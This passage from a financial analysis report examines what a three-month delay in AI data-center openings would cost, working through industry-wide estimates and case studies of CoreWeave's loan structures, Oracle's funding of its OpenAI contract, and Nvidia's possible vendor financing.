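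| TrendForce, 2027 | $1,500 billion | $375 billion | 33 GW | $80 billion |
| Morgan Stanley, 2027, with leases | $1,580 billion | $395 billion | 35 GW | $84 billion |
| Morgan Stanley, 2027, eight companies | $1,641 billion | $410 billion | 36 GW | $88 billion |

TrendForce's total would buy 33 GW, which happens to be the central figure for new capacity in the estimate Musk cited in August. At $2.4 billion per GW, missed receipts would be $79 billion for 33 GW and $120 billion for the 50 GW that SemiAnalysis expects.

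In every row, missed receipts are about 21% of idle assets because a $45 billion site brings in $9.6 billion a year after running costs, which is 21% of its price. Missed receipts would equal idle assets only if equipment earned back its whole cost in a year.

These totals are rough. They include the cloud companies' spending on warehouses, offices and ordinary servers, which a late power connection for AI chips doesn't affect. The formula also assumes that the delay comes after payment and affects every site. If only a third of the year's capacity is three months late, the $375 billion falls to $125 billion.

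Chip sales provide another estimate, one that excludes the warehouses. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data center products in the quarter it reported in November, so if every customer started using them three months late, about $108 billion of equipment would sit idle. Nvidia's managers expect revenue to grow by roughly 75% in the next fiscal year, according to Kerravala. At that rate, sales of these products in the same quarter a year later would be $188 billion. *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (金融界, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects the world to buy nearly $920 billion of AI servers from all suppliers in 2027, or about $230 billion every three months. A three-month delay could therefore leave hundreds of billions of dollars of chips idle, but only if it affected nearly all of them.

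The gap between payment and revenue can also grow if buyers pay earlier. TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 partly because some suppliers now want buyers to prepay to secure their orders. If buyers paid for all those AI servers one month earlier than before, they would have about $77 billion more tied up, even if every data center opened on schedule.

### When idle equipment creates a new bill

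The owner has already paid for the idle equipment, so it needs new cash only if it was counting on revenue or refinancing to pay its next bills.

Suppose two companies have identical 1 GW sites that both open three months late. The first has $100 billion in the bank and no debt. The delay leaves it with $2.4 billion less than planned when the site opens, but it doesn't have to raise money.

The second company is building another 1 GW site. It bought the first site's chips with its own cash, and a lender has agreed to advance $30 billion against that site once the customer accepts it. The company plans to use this loan to buy the second site's chips, which it must pay for in month 3. Because the first site is late, the loan doesn't arrive until the end of month 5. The company must find $30 billion elsewhere, delay the second order or default on it.

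In that case, the company has nothing more to pay for the first site's chips. It runs short of cash because it has to pay for the next order, so delays are more dangerous when a company is growing fast. A company that had stopped expanding would only have to cover interest and standing costs, while one that doubles its capacity every year always has a larger invoice coming than the last one it paid.

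Most of the industry is closer to the second company's position than it was a year or two ago. Even the four largest US cloud companies together spent about $25 billion more than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, according to 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026). They might therefore have to borrow to replace some of the receipts they miss during a delay, though they can borrow far more easily than a neocloud can.

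### Does "hundreds of billions" hold?

Whether the arithmetic supports Musk's figure depends on which amount he meant. The figures below assume that all of TrendForce's $1.5 trillion goes into AI sites and that every site opens three months late.

| Reading | Amount | Hundreds of billions? |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and buildings paid for but not earning | $375 billion | Yes |
| Bridge funding, if every site had a loan that waits for acceptance | $250 billion | Yes, but few owners borrow this way for every site |
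| Missed receipts at long-contract rents | $80 billion | No |
| Extra interest while sites wait | $30 billion | No |

The first reading is the most natural way to get Musk's number, and his August estimate leads to it too. The 15 GW of waiting chips he warned about then would cost $450 billion at $30 billion per gigawatt. That price may be too high, because at that rate TrendForce's $920 billion of AI servers would include only 31 GW of chips, while the August estimate assumed 45 to 50 GW. Some companies' custom chips cost less than Nvidia's, which could explain part of the difference. But even if $920 billion bought 47.5 GW, the midpoint of that range, the 14.5 GW left waiting would be worth about $280 billion.

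It's much less clear that companies would need to raise this money because of the delay, since they would have raised most of it anyway to buy the equipment. Musk's word "incremental" is fair if he was comparing the industry's total funding with what it would need if everything opened on time, because companies would have $375 billion tied up for as long as the delays lasted. But $375 billion is too high as an estimate of what lenders would have to supply on short notice.

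The bridge funding figure comes closer to that second meaning. With 33 GW opening in a year, a three-month delay keeps about 8.3 GW waiting at any time, which would require $250 billion at $30 billion per gigawatt. But companies that pay from their own cash or issue ordinary bonds don't have to wait for acceptance. Cleary Gottlieb cites an earlier Morgan Stanley forecast that outside investors and lenders will supply about half of the money for data centers through 2028. Halving the estimate gives $125 billion, which is probably still too high because the outside money includes bonds.

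Bridge loans are also the only part of this that would clearly affect working capital as accountants define it. A company that borrows $30 billion for a few months to buy chips reports $30 billion less working capital.

### Longer delays, higher rents and other interest rates

The length of the delay matters most for idle assets. At $1.5 trillion a year, each month of delay adds $125 billion in idle assets, so the total passes $200 billion after about seven weeks. Missed receipts grow by about $27 billion a month and would take seven and a half months to reach the same amount. A delay that long at every site would be far worse than the few months Musk described.

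A higher interest rate would not push the industry's extra interest into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Three months of extra interest on 33 GW would come to about $22 billion if every owner could borrow at 5.9%, and about $37 billion at 10%. For one site, the range is $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion. A higher rate can still ruin a neocloud with thin profits.

The rental price makes a much bigger difference. The next table subtracts running costs of $2.4 billion a year from several 2025 and 2026 prices, again assuming a three-month delay. Nishball and colleagues put the price of GB300, a recent Nvidia system, at about $4.00 per GPU-hour on a six-year contract and $6.75 on a one-year contract. The table converts these prices at the same rate as the $3 price.

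| Price | Rent for 1 GW, per year | Missed by 1 GW | Missed by 33 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| IREN's contract with Microsoft | $9.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $60 billion |
| $3 per GPU-hour, the main example | $12 billion | $2.4 billion | $79 billion |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | $14 billion | $2.9 billion | $96 billion |
| GB300, six-year contract | $16 billion | $3.4 billion | $112 billion |
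| GB300, one-year contract | $27 billion | $6.2 billion | $203 billion |
| Huang's example | $40 billion | $9.4 billion | $310 billion |
| Highest price for capacity available soon | $50 billion | $11.9 billion | $393 billion |

A rent of $12 billion a year is arguably too low. Over five years, the owner would earn $48 billion after running costs, enough to cover the $45 billion purchase but not much of the interest. An owner who accepts that rent must expect substantial income from the site after the first contract ends. Rents for new chips in 2027 may well be higher, particularly since the chips cost more.

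The prices at the bottom of the table, however, can't apply to the whole industry. If all 33 GW rented for $40 billion per GW a year, customers would pay $1.3 trillion a year for the new capacity alone. Companies pay those prices for the limited capacity available within months, and adding much more would push prices down. At Cape Fear Advisors' range of prices for long contracts, a three-month delay across 33 GW would mean $63 billion to $145 billion in missed receipts. That makes $79 billion a fairly cautious estimate, but the total would reach hundreds of billions only if most of the industry rented at short-term prices.

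A delay could cost the AI companies that use the chips more revenue than it costs the owners. Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion a year by selling access to models running on 1 GW of GB300 systems. This estimate comes from a simulation of the companies' most valuable kind of work, and at that rate 33 GW would bring in $3.3 trillion a year. Still, the estimate explains why a customer might pay a very high rent for a few months to get around a delay.

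### Can buyers postpone the chips?

In the example so far, the late owner pays for its chips on the original date. If it learned of the delay early enough, it could ask the supplier to deliver and bill three months later. If the supplier agreed, only the $15 billion site would be idle. The owner would save $0.2 billion a month in interest on the chips, so its peak borrowing would rise by $0.3 billion instead of $0.9 billion, and its later debt would be $1.8 billion higher instead of $2.4 billion. It would still lose the same three months of rent.

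Postponing delivery of all the chips would cut idle assets across the industry from $375 billion to $125 billion. Postponing half would cut them to $250 billion. On its most favorable reading, Musk's figure therefore holds unless buyers can postpone most deliveries or most sites open on time.

Deliveries are sometimes postponed. *Super Micro Computer, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* records that in 2025 a customer's late change to the configuration of an order pushed about $1.5 billion of the server maker's revenue into the next quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft lowered its expected capital spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Some of Microsoft's spending was evidently postponed along with the sites. But the reduction was only about 3%, and Microsoft is one of the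 customers suppliers would most want to please.

Most buyers have less room to negotiate while equipment is scarce. Supply Chain Dive reported in September that Dell's customers were ordering servers further ahead to secure supply, and that shortages had spread from memory and processors to cooling, networking and power parts for racks. A buyer that postpones may lose its place in the queue, and if it has prepaid, the cash is already spent.

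Faster installation would also help. In October Nvidia announced DSX POD, which puts computing equipment and its supporting systems into containers that a factory assembles and tests before shipping. Nvidia says this can cut on-site installation from six months to as little as 14 days, as 中国证券报 reports. The six-month baseline is high, since hyperscalers were already starting Vera Rubin systems in about one month. But a buyer that needs only two weeks to install its chips can safely wait to take delivery until it can see whether the power works. The 14-day figure applies only if the site's electricity, cooling and network connection are ready, so the containers won't help a site that is waiting for a transformer. Nvidia plans to start delivering them in early 2027, too late for buyers who have already accepted chips for sites due to open that spring.

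## CoreWeave: borrowing and customer prepayments

Like the second company in the previous section, CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, has to pay for new chips before its latest sites have earned much, and it borrows most of the money. It leases most of its data centers, and 98% of its revenue comes from customers who commit in advance to buy capacity.

The table shows CoreWeave's figures for the third quarter of 2026. The debt and cash flow figures come from *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), and the others come from *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (EconoTimes, 2026).

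| Third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.661 |
| Operating profit | 0.207 |
| Net interest | 0.846 |
| Net loss | 0.709 |
| Cash from operations | 1.975 |
| Cash spent on equipment | 9.441 |
| Free cash flow | −7.466 |
| Debt on September 30 | 46.873 |
| Contracted future revenue | about 132.5 |

CoreWeave's interest bill was four times its operating profit. Its free cash flow was also negative in the first two quarters, by $4.7 billion and $5.7 billion, bringing the nine-month shortfall to almost $18 billion. The company plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for all of 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue.

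CoreWeave's contracted future revenue is almost three times its debt, but the company earns that revenue only by delivering working capacity. By the end of September it had contracted for more than 4.6 GW of power and was running a little over 1.7 GW, so delays matter most for the remaining 2.9 GW.

### How CoreWeave borrows against a contract

CoreWeave's main tool is the delayed draw term loan (DDTL), in which lenders promise a fixed sum and the borrower takes it in parts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, compared the company's seven loans of this kind. They work roughly like this:

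1. A customer signs a contract, and CoreWeave puts the deal in a separate subsidiary.
2. Lenders promise the subsidiary a sum, with the chips and the contract as collateral.
3. The parent company buys the chips and sells them to the subsidiary, which draws on the loan to pay for most of them.
4. When the site opens, the customer pays into the subsidiary's own account.
5. The account pays the loan first, and anything left over goes to the parent.

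Chips lose value quickly, so the lenders rely mostly on the customer contracts. For instance, the $3.1 billion DDTL 5.0, which CoreWeave (2026) announced in May, pays for equipment dedicated to two customer contracts, and rating agencies placed it only one or two steps below investment grade. Some lenders have accepted contracts that are shorter than the loan. DDTL 5.5, which CoreWeave (2026) announced in August, runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average three. Repayment in the loan's last two years will depend on CoreWeave finding new customers for old chips.

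| Loan | Owed June 30, $ billion | Owed September 30, $ billion | Repayments of principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | 1.300 | 1.139 | Quarterly, under way |
| DDTL 2.0 | 3.190 | 2.796 | Quarterly, under way |
| DDTL 2.1 | 3.000 | 2.494 | Quarterly, under way |
| DDTL 3.0 | 2.215 | 2.323 | Monthly since April 2026 |
| DDTL 4.0 | 2.837 | 4.583 | Monthly by mid-2027, site by site |
| DDTL 5.0 | 1.101 | 2.749 | Monthly from November 2026 |
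| DDTL 5.5 | 0 | 1.555 | Monthly from February 2027 |

These loans totaled $17.6 billion in September, less than 40% of CoreWeave's debt. The parent owes most of the rest, through bonds, convertible notes (debt that holders can exchange for shares) and supplier credit. It needs this money because the deal loans usually cover only part of the cost. Lenders finance 60 to 90% of the equipment, depending on the loan, and the newest loan caps each draw at 70% of that date's capital spending. The parent must cover the rest and pay the interest on its own bonds.

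In the first nine months of 2026, CoreWeave raised much of that money by selling $14.5 billion of senior and convertible notes. In November its chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, said the company did not intend to issue more unsecured parent debt through 2027 at current yields. The principal due in 2027 had risen from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion in a single quarter.

### What a late site does to the loan

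In the 1 GW example, an owner could end up $30 billion short because its lender paid out only after the customer accepted the site. CoreWeave has better terms on DDTL 4.0, an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026. According to the company's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, the loan pays for buying and installing equipment, so money can arrive before a site is finished. CoreWeave can also take a "top-up draw" for sites that meet their delivery requirements, though presumably not for late ones. It must make all its draws by June 30, 2027. If a site is so late that CoreWeave hasn't bought the chips for it by then, the company will need another loan.

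Repayment is the bigger problem. For an on-time site, principal repayment starts when the borrower makes the site's top-up draw. If a site misses its delivery requirements, repayment starts on a separate date for late sites, apparently whether or not the customer has begun to pay. Repayment of the whole loan starts by mid-2027 in any case.

Suppose CoreWeave buys $1 billion of chips for one site and borrows 90% of the price at 7%, about the effective rate on DDTL 4.0. Interest is $5.3 million a month. Repaying the principal in equal monthly parts from July 2027 to March 2032 adds $15.8 million, for a total of $21 million a month. The equal payments are an assumption, because the actual schedule isn't public. If the site is still waiting for power when repayments start, CoreWeave must pay $63 million over a three-month delay, about four times the interest alone, which was all the late owner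 in the 1 GW example had to pay.

DDTL 4.0 requires a reserve that covers about three months of upcoming interest, principal and running costs. If the lenders let CoreWeave use it, the reserve would roughly cover those payments during a delay as long as the one Musk described, but the company would then have to refill it.

Delays affect the older loans differently. DDTL 2.0 and 2.1 require the contracts' expected cash to be at least 1.4 times the remaining payments on the loan. If those payments total $1 billion and a delay cuts the expected cash from $1.4 billion to $1.26 billion, CoreWeave has to repay enough to bring the remaining payments down to $900 million. A customer's agreement to wait may not help. Cape Fear Advisors found a clause in DDTL 2.1 that prevents changes to certain contracts from reducing the scheduled repayments unless the lenders consent.

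If a deal's account runs out of money, the lenders can usually seek payment from the parent, which guarantees all the deal loans except DDTL 4.0 and part of DDTL 3.0. Altogether, lenders have a claim on the parent for $41.6 billion of the company's debt.

CoreWeave saves some money when a developer is late, because most of its leases start only when the building is ready. At the end of March, it had signed leases that had not yet begun, with $40.7 billion in future payments. But its agreements for another 363 MW include payments during construction.

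### The delay of late 2025

CoreWeave has already been through one well-documented delay. In November 2025 its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that an outside data center developer was behind schedule. Fortune (2025) reported how the forecasts for that year changed:

| Forecast for 2025 | Before | After | Change at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.15–5.35 billion | $5.05–5.15 billion | −$0.15 billion |
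| Capital spending | $20–23 billion | $12–14 billion | −$8.5 billion |

The delay barely affected revenue, probably because the late capacity would have earned money for only a few weeks of 2025. CoreWeave earned more than $5 billion in revenue that year and had more than 850 MW running at the end of it, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

The affected customer accepted later delivery and a later end to its contract. Intrator said that the contract kept its full value, which would mean that CoreWeave only postponed the revenue. Even so, revenue is worth less when it arrives later. If the $150 million arrives five years late, and CoreWeave's money costs 7.9% a year (its average in late 2026), it is worth about $103 million at the original date. CoreWeave also has to keep the old chips running for that customer when it could have rented them to someone else.

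CoreWeave's equipment was evidently still arriving faster than the company could put it to work, so the cut in its spending forecast probably does not mean it avoided buying $8.5 billion of chips. Construction in progress on its balance sheet rose by $2.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $6.9 billion, according to CoreWeave's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), and reached $9.4 billion by the end of December.

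Suppliers financed part of CoreWeave's spending. At the end of December, the company had $5.2 billion of purchases on its books that it had not yet paid for. Early in 2026, it converted $1.5 billion of its equipment bills into longer-term loans from suppliers (vendor financing).

### How long equipment waits

On March 31, 2026, CoreWeave had $9.6 billion of construction in progress, almost a quarter of everything it had spent on property and equipment. Its assets in service had grown by about $6.8 billion over the previous three months, or $2.3 billion a month. At that pace, the equipment and building work in progress would take about four months to enter service.

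This only approximates the time between paying for equipment and earning revenue from it. CoreWeave records equipment on receipt, which may be well before or after it pays, and a large site that is years from opening would distort the average. Still, four months is consistent with the 1 GW example's two months of installation and testing plus a modest delay.

Delays also make CoreWeave's reported earnings look better, because interest added to the cost of unfinished assets is not counted in the quarter's loss. This interest came to $97 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a fifth of the interest on its debt, up from $13 million a year earlier.

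By the third quarter, CoreWeave's quarterly capital spending had risen sharply, to $14.5 billion, though the cash figure was only $9.4 billion, partly because suppliers often give it time to pay. The $14.5 billion was $1 billion more than the top of its forecast, because it had brought deliveries forward. If it kept buying at that rate and everything took three months longer to enter service, it would have another $14.5 billion of idle equipment.

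It is hard to tell whether the early deliveries made such a backlog more likely. CoreWeave said it was speeding up delivery to customers, and revenue rose 42% from the previous quarter. But as Global Data Center Hub points out, the company raised its revenue and profit forecasts without raising the amount of power it expected to have running at year-end, just over 1.85 GW. Some of the extra revenue came from price increases, which managers put at about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. Those increases support Chollet's point about scarcity.

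### Customers who pay first

Scarcity also lets CoreWeave ask for money early. Managers said in November that customers had prepaid on 70% of the year's deals, in some cases for the whole contract.

With a prepayment, the customer finances part of the gap. The 1 GW site described earlier costs $45 billion and earns $12 billion a year in rent, and its owner borrows at 8%. If the customer pays the first year's rent when the chips arrive, the owner has to borrow only $33 billion, and a three-month delay costs it $0.66 billion in extra interest instead of $0.9 billion. The customer, whose $12 billion is tied up for three more months, pays $0.24 billion if it also borrows at 8%. The total is still $0.9 billion, and it falls only if the customer can borrow at a lower rate, as a company like Microsoft certainly can.

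Once the site opens, the owner also has to cover a year of running costs and interest with no rent coming in, because the customer has already paid it. CoreWeave records prepaid money as deferred revenue, a liability that shrinks as it provides the service. In the first quarter of 2026, $304 million of its revenue, about 15% of the total, came from these prepayments and brought in no new cash.

CoreWeave's deferred revenue rose by $2.127 billion in the third quarter, more than its $1.975 billion of cash from operations. Global Data Center Hub concludes that customer advances exceeded everything else the business brought in. If so, operations would have used $152 million of cash without those advances.

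That probably understates the cash produced by the rest of the business, because deferred revenue can also rise when CoreWeave invoices for future service before the customer pays. Unpaid customer bills rose by $1.741 billion in the same quarter. If all of those were invoices for future service, customers would have paid only $0.4 billion in advance, and the rest of the business would have produced $1.6 billion. Much of the increase must be ordinary billing by a fast-growing company, so the actual figure is between the two estimates. Even $1.6 billion is small beside $9.4 billion of equipment purchases.

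Intrator expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from signed contracts in the three months after November 10, compared with the $3.5 billion that prepayments added to operating cash in the first nine months of the year. The $9 billion would exceed a free cash flow shortfall like the third quarter's by $1.5 billion. But more than $3 billion of it relates to equipment that is already running, so less than $6 billion can be for capacity customers are still waiting to get.

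Customer prepayments don't count as debt, but accounting rules treat some long prepayments as containing a loan from the customer, and the company has to record interest on them. CoreWeave's net interest in the first quarter was $109 million higher than the interest on its debt, and most of the difference probably comes from prepayments. Spread over its deferred revenue, that would be a little over 5% a year, which is less than the 7.9% CoreWeave pays on average for its debt and far less than the rate on new bonds.

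### What a customer can reclaim

CoreWeave's accounts suggest that customers' rights after a late delivery vary by contract. The customer in the 2025 case accepted a later end date for its contract. CoreWeave also subtracts from its contracted future revenue an estimate of what it may lose to delivery delays, so other contracts must allow customers to pay less. It makes a separate deduction for credits it may owe when its service is unavailable.

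CoreWeave may also owe some customers their money back. In the first quarter of 2026 it moved $1.3 billion from deferred revenue to "customer liabilities". Companies normally do this when they no longer expect to earn the money by providing the original service and might have to return it or apply it to something else. CoreWeave gave no reason alongside the figure, so it isn't evidence that a late site caused the change. A year earlier, the company had reclassified a $230 million customer deposit as debt.

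Prepaying weakens a customer's position when a site is late. A customer that pays monthly can keep its cash until the capacity works, but one that has prepaid must ask CoreWeave for a refund when the company has probably spent the money on chips. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, the prepaying customer would normally rank behind the lenders who hold those chips as collateral, unless its contract gave it security. A large prepayment makes sense mainly for customers who are confident that CoreWeave will survive, or who can't get the capacity any other way.

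### The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt

In October 2026 investors doubted that. A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. The price of swaps on CoreWeave's debt reached a record in mid-October and implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years, Osmonbekov reported.

A 60% chance of default over five years is a default rate of about 18% a year. On the usual assumption that bondholders would recover 40% of their money, each default would cost insurers 60% of the amount insured, so the corresponding premium is about 11% a year, or $1.1 million to insure $10 million of bonds. Default probabilities inferred from premiums usually overstate the real risk, since sellers of the insurance want a profit for bearing it. But bond investors were worried too. *CoreWeave arrests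 stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that yields on some CoreWeave bonds had recently passed 16%, compared with 9.75% on the five-year notes the company sold in April.

Selling shares had become a poor alternative. CoreWeave sold some at $87.20 in January and at $109 in April. By November 10 the company was worth $22.4 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026), which works out to roughly $40 a share. At that price, its new program to sell up to 35 million shares would raise at most about $1.4 billion, less than a fifth of the third quarter's cash shortfall.

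When Musk predicted that many neoclouds would fail, CoreWeave answered that lenders "distinguish between speculative capacity" and businesses with contracted revenue, creditworthy customers and a record of delivery. Its own loans partly support this. In March, lenders charged about 7% on DDTL 4.0, which the parent doesn't guarantee, while the parent was paying 10% on its senior notes. They evidently trusted some of CoreWeave's customers more than they trusted CoreWeave. That helps the company finance new deals, but it is less comforting for the parent's bondholders, who are paid from the cash left over from those deals.

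The distinction is also mostly about demand. A contract with a strong customer makes it much less likely that finished capacity will sit empty, but a customer who hasn't prepaid usually owes nothing until the site works. To assess the risk of the delays Musk described in November, lenders would have to judge the developer, the grid connection and the cooling at each site. DDTL 4.0 sets separate repayment dates for late sites, which suggests that some lenders already do this.

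## Oracle: funding data centers for OpenAI before it pays

Unlike CoreWeave, Oracle has an older business to draw on, selling databases and business software. Cloud services passed half of its revenue only in fiscal 2026, which ended on May 31, 2026. But that year Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centers, while its operations brought in about $32 billion. That left free cash flow at minus $23.7 billion, according to *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026). Much of the spending is for one customer, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

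### The $300 billion contract

In July 2025, OpenAI said that it and Oracle planned 4.5 GW of US data centers beyond their first campus in Abilene, Texas (EconoTimes, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, 2026). OpenAI will reportedly pay Oracle about $300 billion for computing power over five years (Faisal, *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded*, 2026). If that buys all 4.5 GW for the full five years, the price is $13.3 billion per gigawatt a year. This is close to the $12 billion assumed in the 1 GW example and the roughly $14 billion OpenAI pays Microsoft, so Oracle seems to be getting an ordinary price for a long contract.

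Oracle leases data centers from outside developers, such as the Abilene campus that Crusoe built, and buys the chips and network equipment that go into them. At the costs in the 1 GW example, hardware for 4.5 GW would cost $135 billion, and developers would pay about another $68 billion for buildings, power and cooling.

The contract itself is not public, and three of its terms matter a great deal here:

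- **When OpenAI starts to pay.** Oracle normally records cloud revenue as it provides the service, so OpenAI's regular payments probably start site by site, as each one begins to work.
- **Whether OpenAI pays anything in advance.** In its annual report, Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the company mentions prepayments under some contracts, without naming the customers.
- **Who pays for a late site.** OpenAI may have a right to credits or to cancel, and Oracle may be able to pass some of the cost to the developer.

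By default, most of the cost probably falls on Oracle, because it owns the chips. Oracle warned investors in the same report, five months before Musk's post, that data centers may require "significant cash outlays before, or in excess of, the revenues" they generate. It added that this could increase its need for outside financing or force it to delay other investments. Oracle's leases typically don't match the length of its customers' contracts, so it could still owe rent on a building after OpenAI's five-year contract ends.

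### The last $20 billion

Oracle sold $20 billion of shares between June and August 2026. At its investor day on October 28, it promised to raise no more than another $20 billion through May 2030, half in shares and half in debt. 东方财富网's *甲骨文指引2028财年下半年自由现金流转正 股价涨超10%* (2026) reports that the limit excludes refinancing of existing debt, and that the chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, called it the final amount for this round of investment.

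Oracle used the whole allowance almost immediately. On November 2 it sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each, for about $9.9 billion after fees, and it raised about $10.0 billion from notes that mature between 2029 and 2046. EconoTimes reports interest rates of 7.000% to 8.650%, so interest on the notes will cost Oracle between $0.7 billion and $0.9 billion a year. Those rates are lower than CoreWeave's on its recent borrowing but high for a company with an investment-grade rating. The rating agency S&P had cut Oracle to one notch above junk in July.

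The timing was lucky, because by November 20 the shares had fallen to $101.19, according to 金融界's *AI融资压力缓解的信号! 甲骨文重磅官宣OpenAI大单履约资金落实，盘后股价强劲反弹* (2026). At that price, Oracle would have had to sell about 15% more shares to raise the same sum.

Still, $20 billion is only about 15% of the estimated hardware bill for OpenAI. Oracle expects to cover part of the rest with vendor financing, customer prepayments and "customer-provided hardware", chips the customer buys and Oracle installs and runs.

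Customers have probably already started paying early. In the quarter from June to August, Oracle (2026) reported $23 billion of cash from operations on revenue of $19.3 billion. Cash from operations was about $15 billion higher than in the same quarter a year earlier, while revenue was only $4.5 billion higher. Prepayments are the most likely explanation for most of the difference. Without that extra $10 billion or so, free cash flow for the quarter would have been around minus $15 billion instead of minus $5 billion. Oracle also booked more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the quarter and said that, because of how it had structured them, it would not have to raise more capital.

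### What a three-month slip does to the forecasts

Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, which runs from December 2027 to May 2028, and to reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Analysts had expected it to still be negative that year. The forecast depends on two schedules from the investor day.

Oracle expects capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and to fall somewhat in 2029. 东方财富网 cites media reports that managers expect to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027. Oracle had spent about $28 billion of that by the end of August, which leaves an average of roughly $22 billion a quarter for the rest of the fiscal year.

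The second is for openings. Maxson said Oracle would add 7 GW and have more than 10 GW by the end of fiscal 2028. These figures cover all its customers and don't include dates for individual sites. If the 7 GW opens evenly between November 2026 and May 2028, Oracle has to add 1.1 GW a quarter. It delivered 0.85 GW between June and August, almost three times as much as in the quarter before.

Oracle therefore plans to open data centers faster while spending less per quarter. From June to August it spent about $33 billion for each gigawatt it delivered. At that rate, delivering 1.1 GW a quarter would cost $36 billion, $14 billion more than the reported plan allows. Some of the June to August spending probably went to chips for later sites, so the real gap may be smaller. But suppliers and customers evidently have to pay for much of the hardware.

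The next table estimates what happens if every new site opens three months late. It assumes each gigawatt brings in $0.8 billion a month after running costs, as in the 1 GW example, and that openings and spending both fall by a third from June 2028. The last two columns show the change in Oracle's free cash flow, in billions of dollars.

| Period | Oracle's forecast | Chips arrive on time | Chips also come three months late |
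|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 to May 2027 | Negative | −5 | +17 |
| June to November 2027 | Negative | −5 | −5 |
| December 2027 to May 2028 | Positive | −5 | −5 |
| Fiscal 2029 | At least 30 | −8 | −15 |

If the chips arrive on time, Oracle pays for them as planned and loses only rent. If they are late too, about $22 billion of spending moves past the end of fiscal 2027, so that year looks much better than forecast. Fiscal 2029 spending is then higher, because three months at the peak rate replace three months at a lower one.

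In both cases, a delay lowers free cash flow in the half-year when it is supposed to turn positive. Oracle hasn't said how positive it expects free cash flow to be, so a $5 billion reduction could easily keep it negative until fiscal 2029. The $30 billion would shrink to between $15 billion and $22 billion, still far better than analysts expected before October.

The funding need differs more, depending on whether the chips arrive on time. If they do, Oracle would be about $15 billion short of its plan by May 2028, three-quarters of what it had just raised. If they are postponed, it would have about $7 billion more than planned by then. A uniform three-month delay is a harsh test, and Oracle may have left itself some margin. But after November it can't sell more shares or add to its debt without breaking its promise, so it badly needs suppliers who will deliver later or accept later payment.

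### How vendor financing works

Oracle has not said who its financing vendors are or what terms they gave. A simple version for $1 billion of racks would go like this:

1. Oracle orders the racks and agrees to pay, with interest, a year after delivery.
2. The supplier pays its own suppliers for chips, memory and assembly. If it earns Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, this costs it $250 million.
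3. The supplier delivers the racks. It records a $1 billion sale and a $1 billion **receivable**, the accounting term for money a customer owes. Oracle records $1 billion of equipment and $1 billion of debt.
4. The site opens two months later and starts to earn rent.
5. Oracle pays at the end of the year.

A year of supplier credit is rarely long enough for rent to cover the price of the chips. In the 1 GW example, $30 billion of chips brings in $0.8 billion a month, so $1 billion of chips brings in about $27 million a month. After ten months of service, Oracle would have collected $270 million toward a $1 billion bill, or only $190 million if the site opened three months late. It would have to refinance the rest. Oracle would need more than three years of credit to repay the supplier from rent alone.

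During a delay, the supplier waits for cash. Musk's phrase fits the accountant's definition here because a receivable due within a year is a current asset. The supplier has as much working capital as if Oracle had paid in cash, but it can't pay its own bills with a receivable. If Oracle gets three years to pay, most of the receivable counts as a long-term asset, and the supplier's working capital falls.

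A supplier can also help a buyer without waiting for its money by guaranteeing a bank loan to the buyer. The bank pays for the racks at once, and the supplier owes the bank only if the buyer defaults. The guarantee creates no receivable and appears mainly in the notes to the supplier's accounts, where it is much easier to overlook.

| How Oracle gets the chips | Who has money tied up while a site waits | Where to look in the accounts |
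|---|---|---|
| Oracle pays cash | Oracle | Oracle's construction in progress |
| The supplier gives credit | The supplier | The supplier's receivables and Oracle's debt |
| A bank lends, with the supplier's guarantee | The bank, or the supplier after a default | Oracle's debt and the notes to the supplier's accounts |
| The customer provides the hardware | The customer | The customer's construction in progress |

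Vendor financing also makes free cash flow harder to interpret. Under US accounting rules, a buyer that borrows from the seller generally records its later payments as debt repayment rather than capital spending. Oracle could therefore buy chips on several years' credit, report $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029, and use part of that money to pay for chips installed two years earlier. How much this matters depends on terms that Oracle hasn't published.

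### Nvidia's side of the wait

Nvidia is the obvious company to help finance this, since it makes much of the equipment and most of the profit. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it earned $65.3 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends. If it gave every data center customer an extra month to pay, its receivables would rise by about $36 billion. It could cover most of that by skipping buybacks and dividends for one quarter.

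Nvidia's high margin also helps. When Oracle pays cash for $1 billion of racks that then sit idle, it must find $1 billion, about three-quarters of which is Nvidia's margin. When Nvidia waits for payment instead, it only has to find the $250 million that the racks cost to make. Vendor financing therefore reduces the total cash the two companies must find during a delay. It is probably the cheapest source of the money Musk asked about, as long as the buyer eventually pays.

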